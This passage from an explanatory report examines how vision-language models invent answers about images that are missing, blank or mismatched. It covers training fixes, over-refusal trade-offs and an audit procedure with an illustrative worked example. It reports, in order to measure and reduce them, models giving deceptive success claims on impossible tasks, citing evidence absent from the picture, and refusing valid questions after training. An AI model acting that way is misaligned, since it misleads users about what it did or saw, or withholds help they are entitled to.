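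Before training, the configurations produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid images. After training, every configuration improved, and the range fell to between 2.9% and 18.1%. The true rates are probably lower, because human checks showed that the judge flagged too many responses. The team had already seen 712 of the test questions, or overlapping material, during development, but mirages also fell sharply on the other 288.

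The average results for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the problem remains:

| Image and error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image: mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated image: mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind: mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image: false abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images of the same kind are difficult for people too. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of the 140 such cases they checked. For example, the question "Is the heart enlarged?" suits any chest X-ray, and the image may contain no sign that it belongs to another patient.

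The main drawback is false abstention, which varied from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four Qwen runs. The runs with the fewest mirages also had the highest rates of false abstention. An InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but it wrongly abstained on 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the first token of a refusal less likely. In one Qwen run, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

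A simpler alternative is to leave the model unchanged and have a separate program reject images that don't seem to match the question. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one such filter allowed as few mirages as TIDE, with slightly less false abstention. But the TIDE-trained model answered 45.4% of the questions correctly when it had the right image, compared with 38.4% for the original model with the filter. Qwen had the lowest mirage rate to begin with, and on models that produced more mirages, the filter usually did worse than TIDE at the same rate of false abstention.

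The improvement on MMStar came with almost no change in accuracy, which was 56.3% before training and 56.7% after. But TIDE did not significantly improve results on HallusionBench, which tests whether models misdescribe pictures they did receive.

### Why examples of refusal are not enough

One might expect any collection of refusals to teach a model to abstain. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples, using stage 2 only:

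| Training examples | Mirages on invalid images | False abstention on right images |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Right and blank images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Right images and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| All four, with wrong images chosen at random | 5.8% | 24.0% |
| Right images only, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |

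The last row shows the test of generic refusal, in which the model learned the same refusal sentence, but only for unanswerable questions paired with the correct images. It then produced more mirages than the original model. The refusal examples may still have helped a little, since training on correct images alone had raised the mirage rate even more, but they helped much less than blank and wrong images did.

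After training on right and blank images, the model never produced a mirage for a blank image but produced one for 91.6% of wrong images. It had apparently learned to refuse when the image was black rather than to check whether the image contained the evidence.

Random wrong images worked as well as carefully selected ones. The wording of the refusal also made little difference. Using the same refusal for all three kinds of invalid image gave a mirage rate of 5.5%. This makes the method easy to apply, but it also means that TIDE's success does not depend on the model learning to explain what is missing.

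### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

In TIDE, the model learns by imitating refusals that the researchers wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task itself, and training makes the attempts that earn high rewards more likely. OpenAI used this method with GPT-5, rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks.

OpenAI built these tasks around three problems it had seen in earlier models. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. Other tasks required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors. In the third group, OpenAI removed something important from the user's request, such as the image a question was about.

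The reasoning version of GPT-5 did better than o3 on related tests, including the missing-chart test described earlier:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses to coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Abstentions on questions that call for them (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing information. GPT-5 still answered 47% of the questions where it should have abstained. The other tests closely resemble the training tasks, so the habit may not extend far beyond those tasks. These figures don't show how often GPT-5 gave up on tasks it could have completed.

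This kind of reward suits missing images, where the developer already knows the right response, better than it suits the suitcase photograph.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of rewarding refusals, developers can reward a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, do this with a reward that includes

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

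Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose "14 kilograms" has a 15% chance of counting as right. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, its average reward is −0.54. If it states 0.15, its average reward is 0.02, the highest it can get with that answer. This reward therefore penalises overconfidence more than the ordinary scoring discussed earlier. An honest guess still earns more than silence, so the model learns to label its guesses rather than withhold them.

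The model gives separate confidence scores for its reading of the image and for its reasoning. Its confidence in the answer is the harmonic mean of the two, so one low score pulls the result down. The training data doesn't show whether the model read each image correctly, so the team estimates this by hiding 80% of the image and measuring how much the model's word probabilities change, and by checking the model's confidence in each word of its description. The training target for visual confidence is high if hiding the image made a large difference and the model's confidence in its words was high.

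Xiao and colleagues trained their models on 12,000 questions and tested them on 13 benchmarks. On Qwen3-VL-4B, calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.421 to 0.098, compared with 0.167 for the best competing method. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%, but the best competing method reached 70.4%, so most of that gain did not depend on the new reward.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) questions whether the confidence scores reflect the model's reasoning. When the researchers varied parts of the written reasoning, visual confidence barely changed in about 70% to 79% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter version trained by Xiao and colleagues, compared with 64% to 73% for the original model. A score can match average accuracy without depending on what the model has just written about the picture, but such a score is not a judgement of that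 description.

Most of the benchmarks test mathematics, geometry or logic, and their questions have definite answers. A model shown a closed suitcase may perceive it perfectly and reason well but still be unable to determine its weight. It isn't clear whether the perception score or the reasoning score should then be low.

### Real pictures that leave the question open

In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) come closer to this problem by training models on computer-generated pictures with more than one plausible interpretation, one of them dangerous. For example, a picture shows unlabelled capsules that might be vitamins or illegal drugs, and a user might ask how to store them. The model describes the picture, judges whether the description supports a conclusion, and then responds.

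A separate, smaller model scores each of these steps. Reddy and colleagues trained it on 3,000 examples: half were correct, a quarter had a wrong description, and a quarter had a correct description but an overconfident judgement. The scorer learned from the last group to penalise a model that describes unlabelled capsules correctly and then treats them as vitamins. For comparison, the team used the same examples to train another scorer that judged only the final response.

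They then used each scorer to train two small open models. The middle column shows how often the model declined specifically because the picture was ambiguous:

| Model and training | Declined ambiguous pictures for this reason | Correct on clear pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, original | 48.7% | 47.4% |
| Final response scored | 48.3% | 54.7% |
| Every step scored | 61.6% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, original | 59.0% | 60.1% |
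| Final response scored | 55.4% | 62.6% |
| Every step scored | 63.6% | 63.2% |

Scoring every step increased abstention on ambiguous pictures and kept the gain on clear ones. In a separate analysis, scoring every step raised Qwen's false abstention on clear, safe pictures from 0.3% to 4.8%, compared with 11.7% when only the final response was scored.

The evidence is limited. GPT-5.4 helped choose the ambiguous test pictures and graded the responses, and no people checked either step. The team did not repeat the tests with different random seeds. The tests also involve uncertainty about whether something is dangerous, not about a quantity, and only a refusal counts as correct on ambiguous pictures.

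He and Chen used ordinary photographs and trained models to explain what was missing. The explanation matters because a model can refuse correctly for the wrong reason. They also tested an older method that detects unanswerable questions and starts the reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because". With a 3-billion-parameter model, this method chose correctly between answering and refusing 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its replies contained either a right answer or a refusal with a valid explanation. None of He and Chen's six categories of missing evidence is specifically about scale, so their data offer little training for questions about size.

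Suresh and colleagues compared several ways of training models on 10,000 examples from MoHoBench, a set of unanswerable questions about pictures. The test questions had false premises, lacked context, were vaguely worded or asked for subjective judgements. Without an instruction to refuse, the original models refused 14% to 35% of them. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to between 88% and 95%, and ORPO, which also trains on preferences between responses, to between 84% and 94%.

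After this training, nearly a third of some models' replies combined a refusal with an attempt to answer. Suresh and colleagues treat this as a limitation, and some of these replies may well contradict themselves. But the same category would also include good replies, such as "The photograph doesn't show the case's weight, but a packed case this size usually weighs 15 to 23 kilograms."

The trained models did not refuse any of 176 requests to describe a picture. This is reassuring, but describing a picture is easy, so the result doesn't show whether the models would refuse harder questions that the picture answers.

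### Does practice with blank and wrong images carry over?

No study discussed here shows that training on blank and wrong images teaches a model to recognise when a sharp, relevant photograph does not determine a quantity. The closest evidence comes from a test in which Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images. As the blur increased, the abstention rate of a model trained with stage 2 alone rose from 22.2% to 74.8%, so the model did respond to some loss of evidence within a valid image. However, a very blurred picture resembles a blank one, so the result may not carry over to a sharp photograph of, for example, a suitcase.

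Other results suggest that models learn refusals narrowly. Training on blank images did not help models with wrong images, and training on unanswerable questions about valid images did not prevent mirages. The 3-billion-parameter model that He and Chen trained did well on their own photographs but was barely better than chance on other datasets.

TIDE's standard refusal would also be wrong for the question about the suitcase, because the photograph shows the suitcase but not its weight. Developers probably need to add examples like this, with answers that explain which fact is missing and how to get it.

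### Training for ranges and questions

Models can still be overconfident when a prompt asks them for a range. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) asked older versions of GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude for 95% confidence intervals on difficult counting questions, and far fewer than 95% of the intervals contained the true number. One picture showed bamboo with the trunks out of sight, so nobody could count the plants. In 208 queries per model, including some with degraded images, GPT-4V refused to answer nine times, Gemini twice and Claude never.

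Newer models can at least give useful ranges. Yang and colleagues, whose method combines the typical heights of familiar objects, published a prompt in which they ask the model for a "conservative but informative" range in metres and a confidence score. They instruct it not to work out the height from the object's size in pixels, so the range is openly based on the model's prior. They neither trained the model to give these ranges nor corrected the ranges against measured heights.

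Researchers have trained models to ask clarifying questions, though not specifically for reference objects. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) first fine-tunes a model on both ambiguous and clear questions. It then uses direct preference optimization to favour a clarifying question over an immediate answer when the user's question is ambiguous. For clear questions it reverses the preference, so that the model does not learn to ask "Are you referring to…?" every time. The right images in TIDE serve the same purpose.

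*Clarify or Answer* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model on questions about pictures that lack context. When the model needs clarification, it is prompted to ask for "the single missing fact that would determine the answer". If the question is about an object's size, that fact could be the width of something next to it.

### Three answers about a plant

Suppose someone photographs a houseplant against a plain wall and asks, "How tall is this plant?" The plant and its pot together are three times as tall as the pot is wide, but nothing in the picture has a known size. A model could reply in any of these ways:

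- "The plant is 48 centimetres tall."
- "I can't determine the plant's height from this photograph."
- "Probably 36 to 60 centimetres, including the pot. I'm assuming that the pot is 12 to 20 centimetres wide, as many indoor pots are. If you measure its width and multiply by three, you'll get a better estimate."

Suppose the pot is 18 centimetres wide, so the true height is about 54 centimetres. If the owner wants to put the plant on a shelf with 50 centimetres of space above it, the bare number wrongly suggests that it will fit. The refusal avoids that mistake but does not help the owner find out whether it will fit. The range shows that the plant might not fit, and the owner can measure the pot to be sure.

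If the shelf has 80 centimetres of space, the range is enough to conclude that the plant will almost certainly fit. A model that has learned to refuse whenever a photograph lacks a scale would not give this useful answer. A test that counts only unsupported claims would not detect this failure, because the model makes no false claim about the plant.

Many existing scoring methods would not reward the third answer. The program Meivar and colleagues use to score size estimates takes the first number in a reply, so it would read the range as 36 centimetres. Under Suresh and colleagues' labels, the reply would probably count as an attempted answer, even though it explains what the estimate depends on.

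Statisticians have a way to score ranges that could serve as a training signal. For a range that should contain the truth 80% of the time, the penalty is

penalty = width of the range + 10 × distance from the range to the truth

The distance is zero if the truth lies inside the range. With a true height of 54 centimetres, the candidates score as follows:

| Estimate | Width | Distance from the truth | Penalty |
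|---|---|---|---|
| 48 cm | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| 46 to 50 cm | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| 36 to 60 cm | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 5 to 300 cm | 295 | 0 | 295 |

A single number would score better than the 36-to-60 range if it were within 2.4 centimetres of the true value. Over many plants, though, a model scores best by giving ranges that match its real uncertainty, with a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above. None of the training methods described here uses this scoring rule.

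The rule rewards a good range but not the sentence about the pot, so a grader would have to check separately that the stated assumption is reasonable and that the range follows from it. Meivar and colleagues suggest rewarding models for responding consistently to changes in a picture. In this example, the range should narrow if someone puts a bank card against the pot and widen if someone crops the pot out.

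## How to audit a model for such claims

An auditor can test a model by asking it to measure the plant in two photographs, one with a bank card against the pot for scale and one without. If the model answers "48 centimetres" in the same words both times, its users can't tell when the picture supports the figure. An audit repeats this test on many items and counts the results. The auditor only needs to send inputs to the product and read its replies, so a hospital or a consumer group can audit a model whose workings it can't inspect.

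The procedure has six steps:

1. List the facts that users ask about but the product's input cannot fix.
2. For each fact, build pairs of items that differ only in whether the deciding evidence is present.
3. Add copies in which the picture is missing, blank or swapped.
4. Ask about every item in the words users would choose, through the product itself.
5. In a new conversation, ask whether the input settles the question.
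6. Score the replies by rules written down beforehand.

### Choosing the facts and building the pairs

A sample of real questions from users is the best starting point, because people ask things that a test designer would not think of. The auditor sets aside the questions that the input can settle and groups the rest by the missing fact. Each group then needs items like these:

| Fact | Without the evidence | With the evidence | Decoy |
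|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a lamp | The lamp against a plain wall | A ruler stands against the lamp | The ruler lies on a shelf well behind the lamp |
| Speed of a football of known size | Two video frames | The same frames with their times | The same frames, numbered 1 and 2 |
| Sound of a falling plate | The frames alone | The frames with their soundtrack | The frames with another clip's soundtrack |
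| Weight of a closed suitcase | The suitcase alone | An airline tag shows the weight | The tag shows only the destination |

The decoys look like the missing evidence but can't be used to answer the question. Without them, a model could pass by answering whenever it sees a ruler and declining otherwise, without reading the ruler.

The two versions of a pair should match in every other way, so the camera stays on a tripod and the lamp stays in place. The auditor measures the lamp's true height with a tape. If the product shrinks photographs, the ruler's markings must still be legible afterwards, or the model never receives the evidence.

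A ruler with a false scale provides a useful additional test. If each printed "centimetre" is really 1.2 centimetres long, a model that reads the ruler will report a 60-centimetre lamp as 50. A model that still reports 60 is getting the number from somewhere other than the ruler. The distortion should be modest, because a model might reasonably disregard an absurd ruler.

### Missing, blank and swapped pictures

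A *counterfactual input* is a copy of a test item with one thing changed. Missing, blank and swapped pictures are the easiest to make, because the auditor can reuse the same questions without taking new photographs. The questions should name the object. A model shown a mug instead of a lamp could reasonably answer "How tall is this?" with the mug's height, whereas "How tall is this lamp?" lets it point out that the picture doesn't show a lamp.

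A blank picture and a missing picture may seem interchangeable, but they can give very different results. Meivar and colleagues tried both in Metric VQA, their test of size estimates. These are the shares of answers within 10% of the truth for the nine familiar kinds of object:

| Model | Real picture | No picture | Plain grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.6% | 30.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38.9% | 22.5% | 2.8% |
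| InternVL3.5-241B | 30.3% | 24.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.8% | 4.7% | 9.8% |

An auditor who tested Qwen3.5-397B only with the grey picture would conclude that it hardly uses its knowledge of typical sizes, but one who only removed the picture would conclude that this knowledge accounts for most of its score. The smallest model in the table did better with the grey picture than with none.

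These scores don't show why the large models did so badly with grey pictures. The models may have correctly replied that no object was visible, or they may have given useless numbers. In the same study, LLaVA-v1.6 gave a readable number for only one of 331 grey pictures, and Molmo-7B-D returned nothing without a picture. An auditor should therefore test with both a grey picture and no picture, and read the replies. If only one of these can happen in the product, for instance because failed uploads always arrive as no file, that test matters most.

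A model that behaves well with blank pictures may still behave badly with swapped ones, as Ahmed and colleagues found when they trained a model on blank pictures but not swapped ones.

### Asking the questions

The first round of questions should not mention that evidence may be missing or offer "unanswerable" as an option, because users don't do either. It should also keep the product's standing instructions, since an instruction to answer briefly can suppress warnings the model would otherwise give.

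In the second round, the auditor asks directly whether the input contains the information needed, for example, "Can you tell this lamp's height from the photograph?" This needs a new conversation, because the question would otherwise make the model more cautious. Models are far better at answering such questions correctly than at abstaining unprompted, so comparing the two rounds shows whether a model can't identify that information is missing or can identify it but answers anyway.

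Auditors should report results separately for each kind of fact. He and Chen asked models ordinary questions about photographs that did not contain the answer. Qwen3.6-27B abstained on 70.8% of the questions about where things were but on only 12.7% of the counting questions. GPT-5.4-mini abstained on 41.7% and 1.6%, respectively. A single average would depend mostly on how many counting questions the test included.

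Replies also vary from run to run, so the auditor should run each item several times. But ten replies about one lamp are less useful than one reply about each of ten objects, because the replies about the lamp probably share a mistake.

### What to score

| Score | Which items | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified assertion | Without the evidence | A figure with no range and no stated assumption |
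| Hedged estimate | Without the evidence | A range, or a figure with the assumption behind it |
| Abstention | Without the evidence | A statement that the input doesn't settle the question, with no estimate |
| False abstention | With the evidence | The same statement, although the evidence is there |
| Invented evidence | All | A reference to something the input doesn't contain |
| Range coverage | Every reply with a range | The share of ranges that contain the true value |

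Some replies will be hard to classify, so the rules should settle likely cases in advance. "About 45 centimetres" counts as an unqualified assertion, because a person who had measured the lamp and rounded the result would say the same. "I can't tell exactly, but table lamps are usually 35 to 60 centimetres tall" counts as a hedged estimate, although it begins like an abstention.

Invented evidence needs its own score because it can appear in a reply with any of the other scores. For example, a reply might give a sensible range but justify it by citing a power socket that isn't in the picture.

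An unqualified assertion still counts as one even if the model guessed the figure correctly, because the audit measures whether the reply represents its evidence honestly.

### A worked audit

Suppose a second-hand shop has an app that answers buyers' questions about its photographs. An auditor photographs 100 household objects twice each, with and without a ruler, and asks how tall each one is. The results, which are invented, look like this:

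| Photograph without the ruler | Replies | Photograph with the ruler | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified assertion | 62 | Within 10% of the true height | 78 |
| Hedged estimate | 27 | Further from the true height | 15 |
| Abstention | 11 | False abstention | 7 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

The rate of unqualified assertion is 62%. The 95% confidence interval, which reflects sampling error from testing only 100 objects, is about 52% to 71%. Of the 62 unqualified figures, 24 were within 10% of the true height, so a test that scored only accuracy would have counted them as successes.

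Eighteen of the replies about photographs without a ruler (18%, interval 12% to 27%) cited invented evidence, such as a door frame behind a lamp that stood against a bare wall. Fifteen of the eighteen were unqualified assertions and three were hedged estimates.

The false abstention rate is 7%, with an interval from 3% to 14%. A low rate is not enough on its own, because a model that never abstains would score 0%. A model that always abstains would have a perfect abstention rate without the ruler but be useless with it. Scoring whole pairs catches both failures. The app passes a pair if it gets the height right with the ruler and, without it, either abstains or gives a hedged estimate, citing nothing invented in either reply. A model that always abstains or always gives a bare figure would pass no pairs. The app passed 29 of the 100.

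Twenty of the hedged estimates included a range, and 13 of those ranges (65%) contained the true height. With so few ranges, the 95% confidence interval for this coverage rate runs from 43% to 82%. The auditor should also report how wide the ranges are, because a range like "5 to 300 centimetres" would nearly always contain the true height.

In the second round, the auditor asked the app whether each photograph showed the object's height. The app's answer was no for 84 of the 100 photographs without a ruler, including 50 of the 62 for which it had given an unqualified figure. Its answer was yes for 91 of those with a ruler. The app can therefore usually detect when a photograph doesn't show the height, so the shop might start by changing the app's instructions.

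Finally, the auditor sent the same 100 questions in three ways. The app stated a height in 8 cases with no picture, 3 with a black picture and 34 with a picture of some other object. The shop should first check how often its software attaches the wrong photograph.

Suppose the shop then changes the app, and a new audit of 100 objects finds no unqualified assertions at all. The true rate could still be about 3%. If the app made such an assertion 3% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 100 tries would be

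0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean result would then occur about one time in 20, which is the usual limit for ruling something out. As a rule of thumb, no failures in n tries rules out rates above about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries with no failures. If buyers ask the app 50,000 such questions a month, a 3% rate means 1,500 unsupported figures. The calculation also assumes that the test objects resemble the ones buyers ask about, so you would learn little about wardrobes from testing a hundred lamps. The second audit also needs new objects, because the shop may have tuned the app on the old ones.

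### Checking the judge

Two people can read the few hundred replies in a small audit. Larger audits usually have an AI model score the replies, and somebody has to check its scoring.

Ahmed and colleagues' study of mirages is a good example of checking AI judges against human labels. Two people labelled 420 replies without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided, and a third person settled disagreements. The researchers then compared these labels with the decisions of two judges. GPT-5.5 received captions of the pictures the model had been shown, while GPT-4o-mini received only the reply.

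| | Judge with captions | Judge with the reply only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real mirages it flagged (recall) | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Share of its flags that were real mirages (precision) | 60.4% | 48.3% |
| Agreement with people beyond chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect) | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Both judges caught nearly all the mirages but also flagged many acceptable replies. The judge given only the reply did worse, partly because it had no record of which picture the model had received. If a model gets a photograph of a cat by mistake and describes the cat, that judge may count the description as a mirage. That judge also put the original models' mirage rates at 70% to 98%, well above the 45% to 88% given earlier.

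An auditor who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate ≈ flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

If the judge with captions flags 30% of replies, the corrected rate is 0.30 × 0.604 (precision) ÷ 0.957 (recall), or about 19%. The precision must be measured on the same kind of replies as those being audited. When mirages are rare, a larger share of the flags will be mistakes, so precision measured on a model that produces many mirages will be too high for one that produces few. Ahmed and colleagues found that correcting the rates did not change the ranking of the five models they checked by hand, so a biased judge may still be good enough to compare versions of a product.

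### Items that give themselves away

Public test sets can save an auditor work, but some contain clues that reveal which questions are unanswerable. To look for such clues, He and Chen trained a small network on either the picture alone or the question and its answer options alone. If neither part reveals whether a question is answerable, the network should do no better than always choosing the more common label.

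| Test | Always choosing the commoner label | From the question alone | From the picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 54% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MM-UPD | 53% | 90.2% | 54.4% |
| TUBench | 51% | 68.7% | 60.9% |
| VAD-R (He and Chen's own test) | 50% | 48.2% | 47.6% |

In TUBench, the worst leak is the blanked-out table cells mentioned earlier. A model could learn to refuse whenever it sees a blank cell, even if the question is about a different row. In the geometry and photograph questions, the wording revealed the answer about 77% of the time.

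The MM-UPD figure needs careful interpretation. One part of the test removes the right answer from the options, and the network detected this from the text 99.8% of the time, which is a real flaw in the test. Another part replaces the options with ones that don't fit the question. The network detected these 98.1% of the time, but a person could too, because a question about a colour followed by four animals makes no sense with any picture.

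A leak also doesn't prove that a particular model exploited it. He and Chen's network learned from labelled examples, which a model taking the test for the first time doesn't have. Leaks matter most when developers train on questions from the same source.

The matched pairs described above use the same wording in both versions, so the wording can't leak information. The picture still could, so the pairs need decoys.

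### What the abstention tests leave out

UNK-VQA contains thousands of everyday photographs and questions, altered so that they no longer fit together. Its makers hid objects, pasted in copies, added details to questions or removed them. He and Chen ran its two official versions on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Asked only whether each question was answerable, the model was right 52.4% of the time. Given three answers and an "unanswerable" option, it was right 18.7% of the time, although random choice would give 25%. (Replies that the scoring program could not read counted as wrong.)

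A model's average score on TUBench can hide large differences between categories. The F1 scores reported by He and Chen are high only if a model catches most of the unanswerable questions and rarely flags answerable ones. Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 72.6 out of 100 on tables but 10.1 on geometry, and GPT-4o scored 59.6 on tables and 19.5 on geometry.

UNK-VQA, MM-UPD and TUBench all indicate in the options or the instructions that a question may be unanswerable, so they correspond to the second round of the audit, not the first. They also don't reward an estimate that is clearly labelled as one.

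AbstentionBench covers more reasons for abstaining, including, according to Hasanov and colleagues, false premises, vague questions and outdated information. But it contains only text, so GPT-5's score of 53%, mentioned earlier, doesn't measure what the model does when a chart is missing.

HallusionBench uses paired questions to test whether a model's answers depend on the picture, but it mostly detects misreading. When TIDE was applied to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model produced fewer mirages, but its HallusionBench score only rose from 56.2% to 56.7%. An auditor who used only this test would have missed the reduction in mirages.

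### Tests of whether a model needs the picture

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *DISSECT*, collected 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions from school textbooks and exams. They give each question to a model in five ways:

- the picture and the question
- the question alone
- a single picture with the question printed on it
- the picture with labels that people have added, and the question
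- the model's own description of the picture, and the question

If a model does better from its own description than from the picture, it can pick out the relevant details but fails to use them. When answering from their own descriptions, the open models gained about 8 percentage points in chemistry and 6 in biology, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than one.

Asking a model the questions without their pictures gives a blind baseline. GPT-5 got 71.2% of the chemistry questions right with pictures and 24.3% without. In biology it got 78.3% and 51.2%. On average, the models kept 37% of their chemistry score and 68% of their biology score without pictures. Kukreja and colleagues had removed by hand the questions that a person could answer without the picture, but one of their examples asks which chamber of the heart receives deoxygenated blood from the body, which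 anyone who has studied biology can answer without a diagram. Screening by hand evidently misses many questions that a model can answer from memory.

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, keep the picture and change the question. They took 540 pictures from existing tests and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder questions about each. For the hardest version, Gemini received only the picture, so the wording owed nothing to the original question. These are some of the scores:

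| Model | Original question | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 10.0% |

The drop probably occurred because the new questions are harder. Singla and colleagues take it as a first sign that models rely on clues in the wording, but when they removed the pictures, six small open models got only 5% to 9% of the original questions right, so the wording can't have helped those models much. They did not run this check on the closed models, which may be better at guessing.

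Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers that Gemini wrote for the hardest version, so an auditor should check an AI-written answer key before trusting it. The judge, Qwen3-14B, comes from the same family as the two models that scored highest on that version. It may have favoured them, though the study contains no evidence that it did.

DISSECT and the test by Singla and colleagues both score only whether an answer is correct. If a model without the picture replies "There is no diagram", it gets the same mark as one that describes an imaginary diagram and chooses the wrong answer. A low blind baseline (the score without pictures) can therefore come from a model that admits the picture is missing or from one that guesses badly, and an auditor can tell which only by reading the replies.

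### Is B-Clean a fair test?

B-Clean, a procedure from *MIRAGE*, removes benchmark questions that models can answer without the pictures. The auditor chooses the models to compare and gives them the whole benchmark without pictures. The auditor then drops every question that at least one model gets right and tests the models on the rest with the pictures. Optionally, the auditor can also train a text-only model on the dropped questions and remove any remaining questions that it can answer.

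The Stanford team applied the basic version to three benchmarks, using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro:

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 240 of 1,042 | 514 of 2,000 | 428 of 1,730 |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
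| Gemini 3 Pro, before and after | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean removed about three-quarters of the questions, but lucky guesses alone would have removed many of them. If three models guessed at random on MicroVQA, which offers five options per question, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%. With the four options in MMMU-Pro, it would be 58%. B-Clean therefore discards many questions that do require the picture, and it discards more with each model added to the comparison.

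The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard for the models that did the filtering, because each of them got every remaining question wrong without the picture. If one of these models ignored the pictures and repeated its earlier answers, it would score 0%. A new model that ignored the pictures and guessed at random would score 20% on MicroVQA, because the filter didn't remove the questions it would guess correctly. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below random guessing, which may mean that it sometimes repeated its earlier wrong answer even when it had the picture.

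*MIRAGE* acknowledges this limit and warns against comparing the cleaned scores with those of models that took no part in the filtering. Comparing the participants with each other is fairer, since all of them lose their successful guesses. But the changes in ranking that *MIRAGE* reports are weak evidence. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, where their scores after cleaning differed by 2.0 and 1.1 percentage points. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size on about 500 questions. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

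B-Clean is useful for choosing among a fixed set of models, but anyone who adds a model has to repeat the filtering. An auditor who wants a result that doesn't depend on the other models can keep all the questions and run each one with and without the picture. The auditor then reports how many answers the picture changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.
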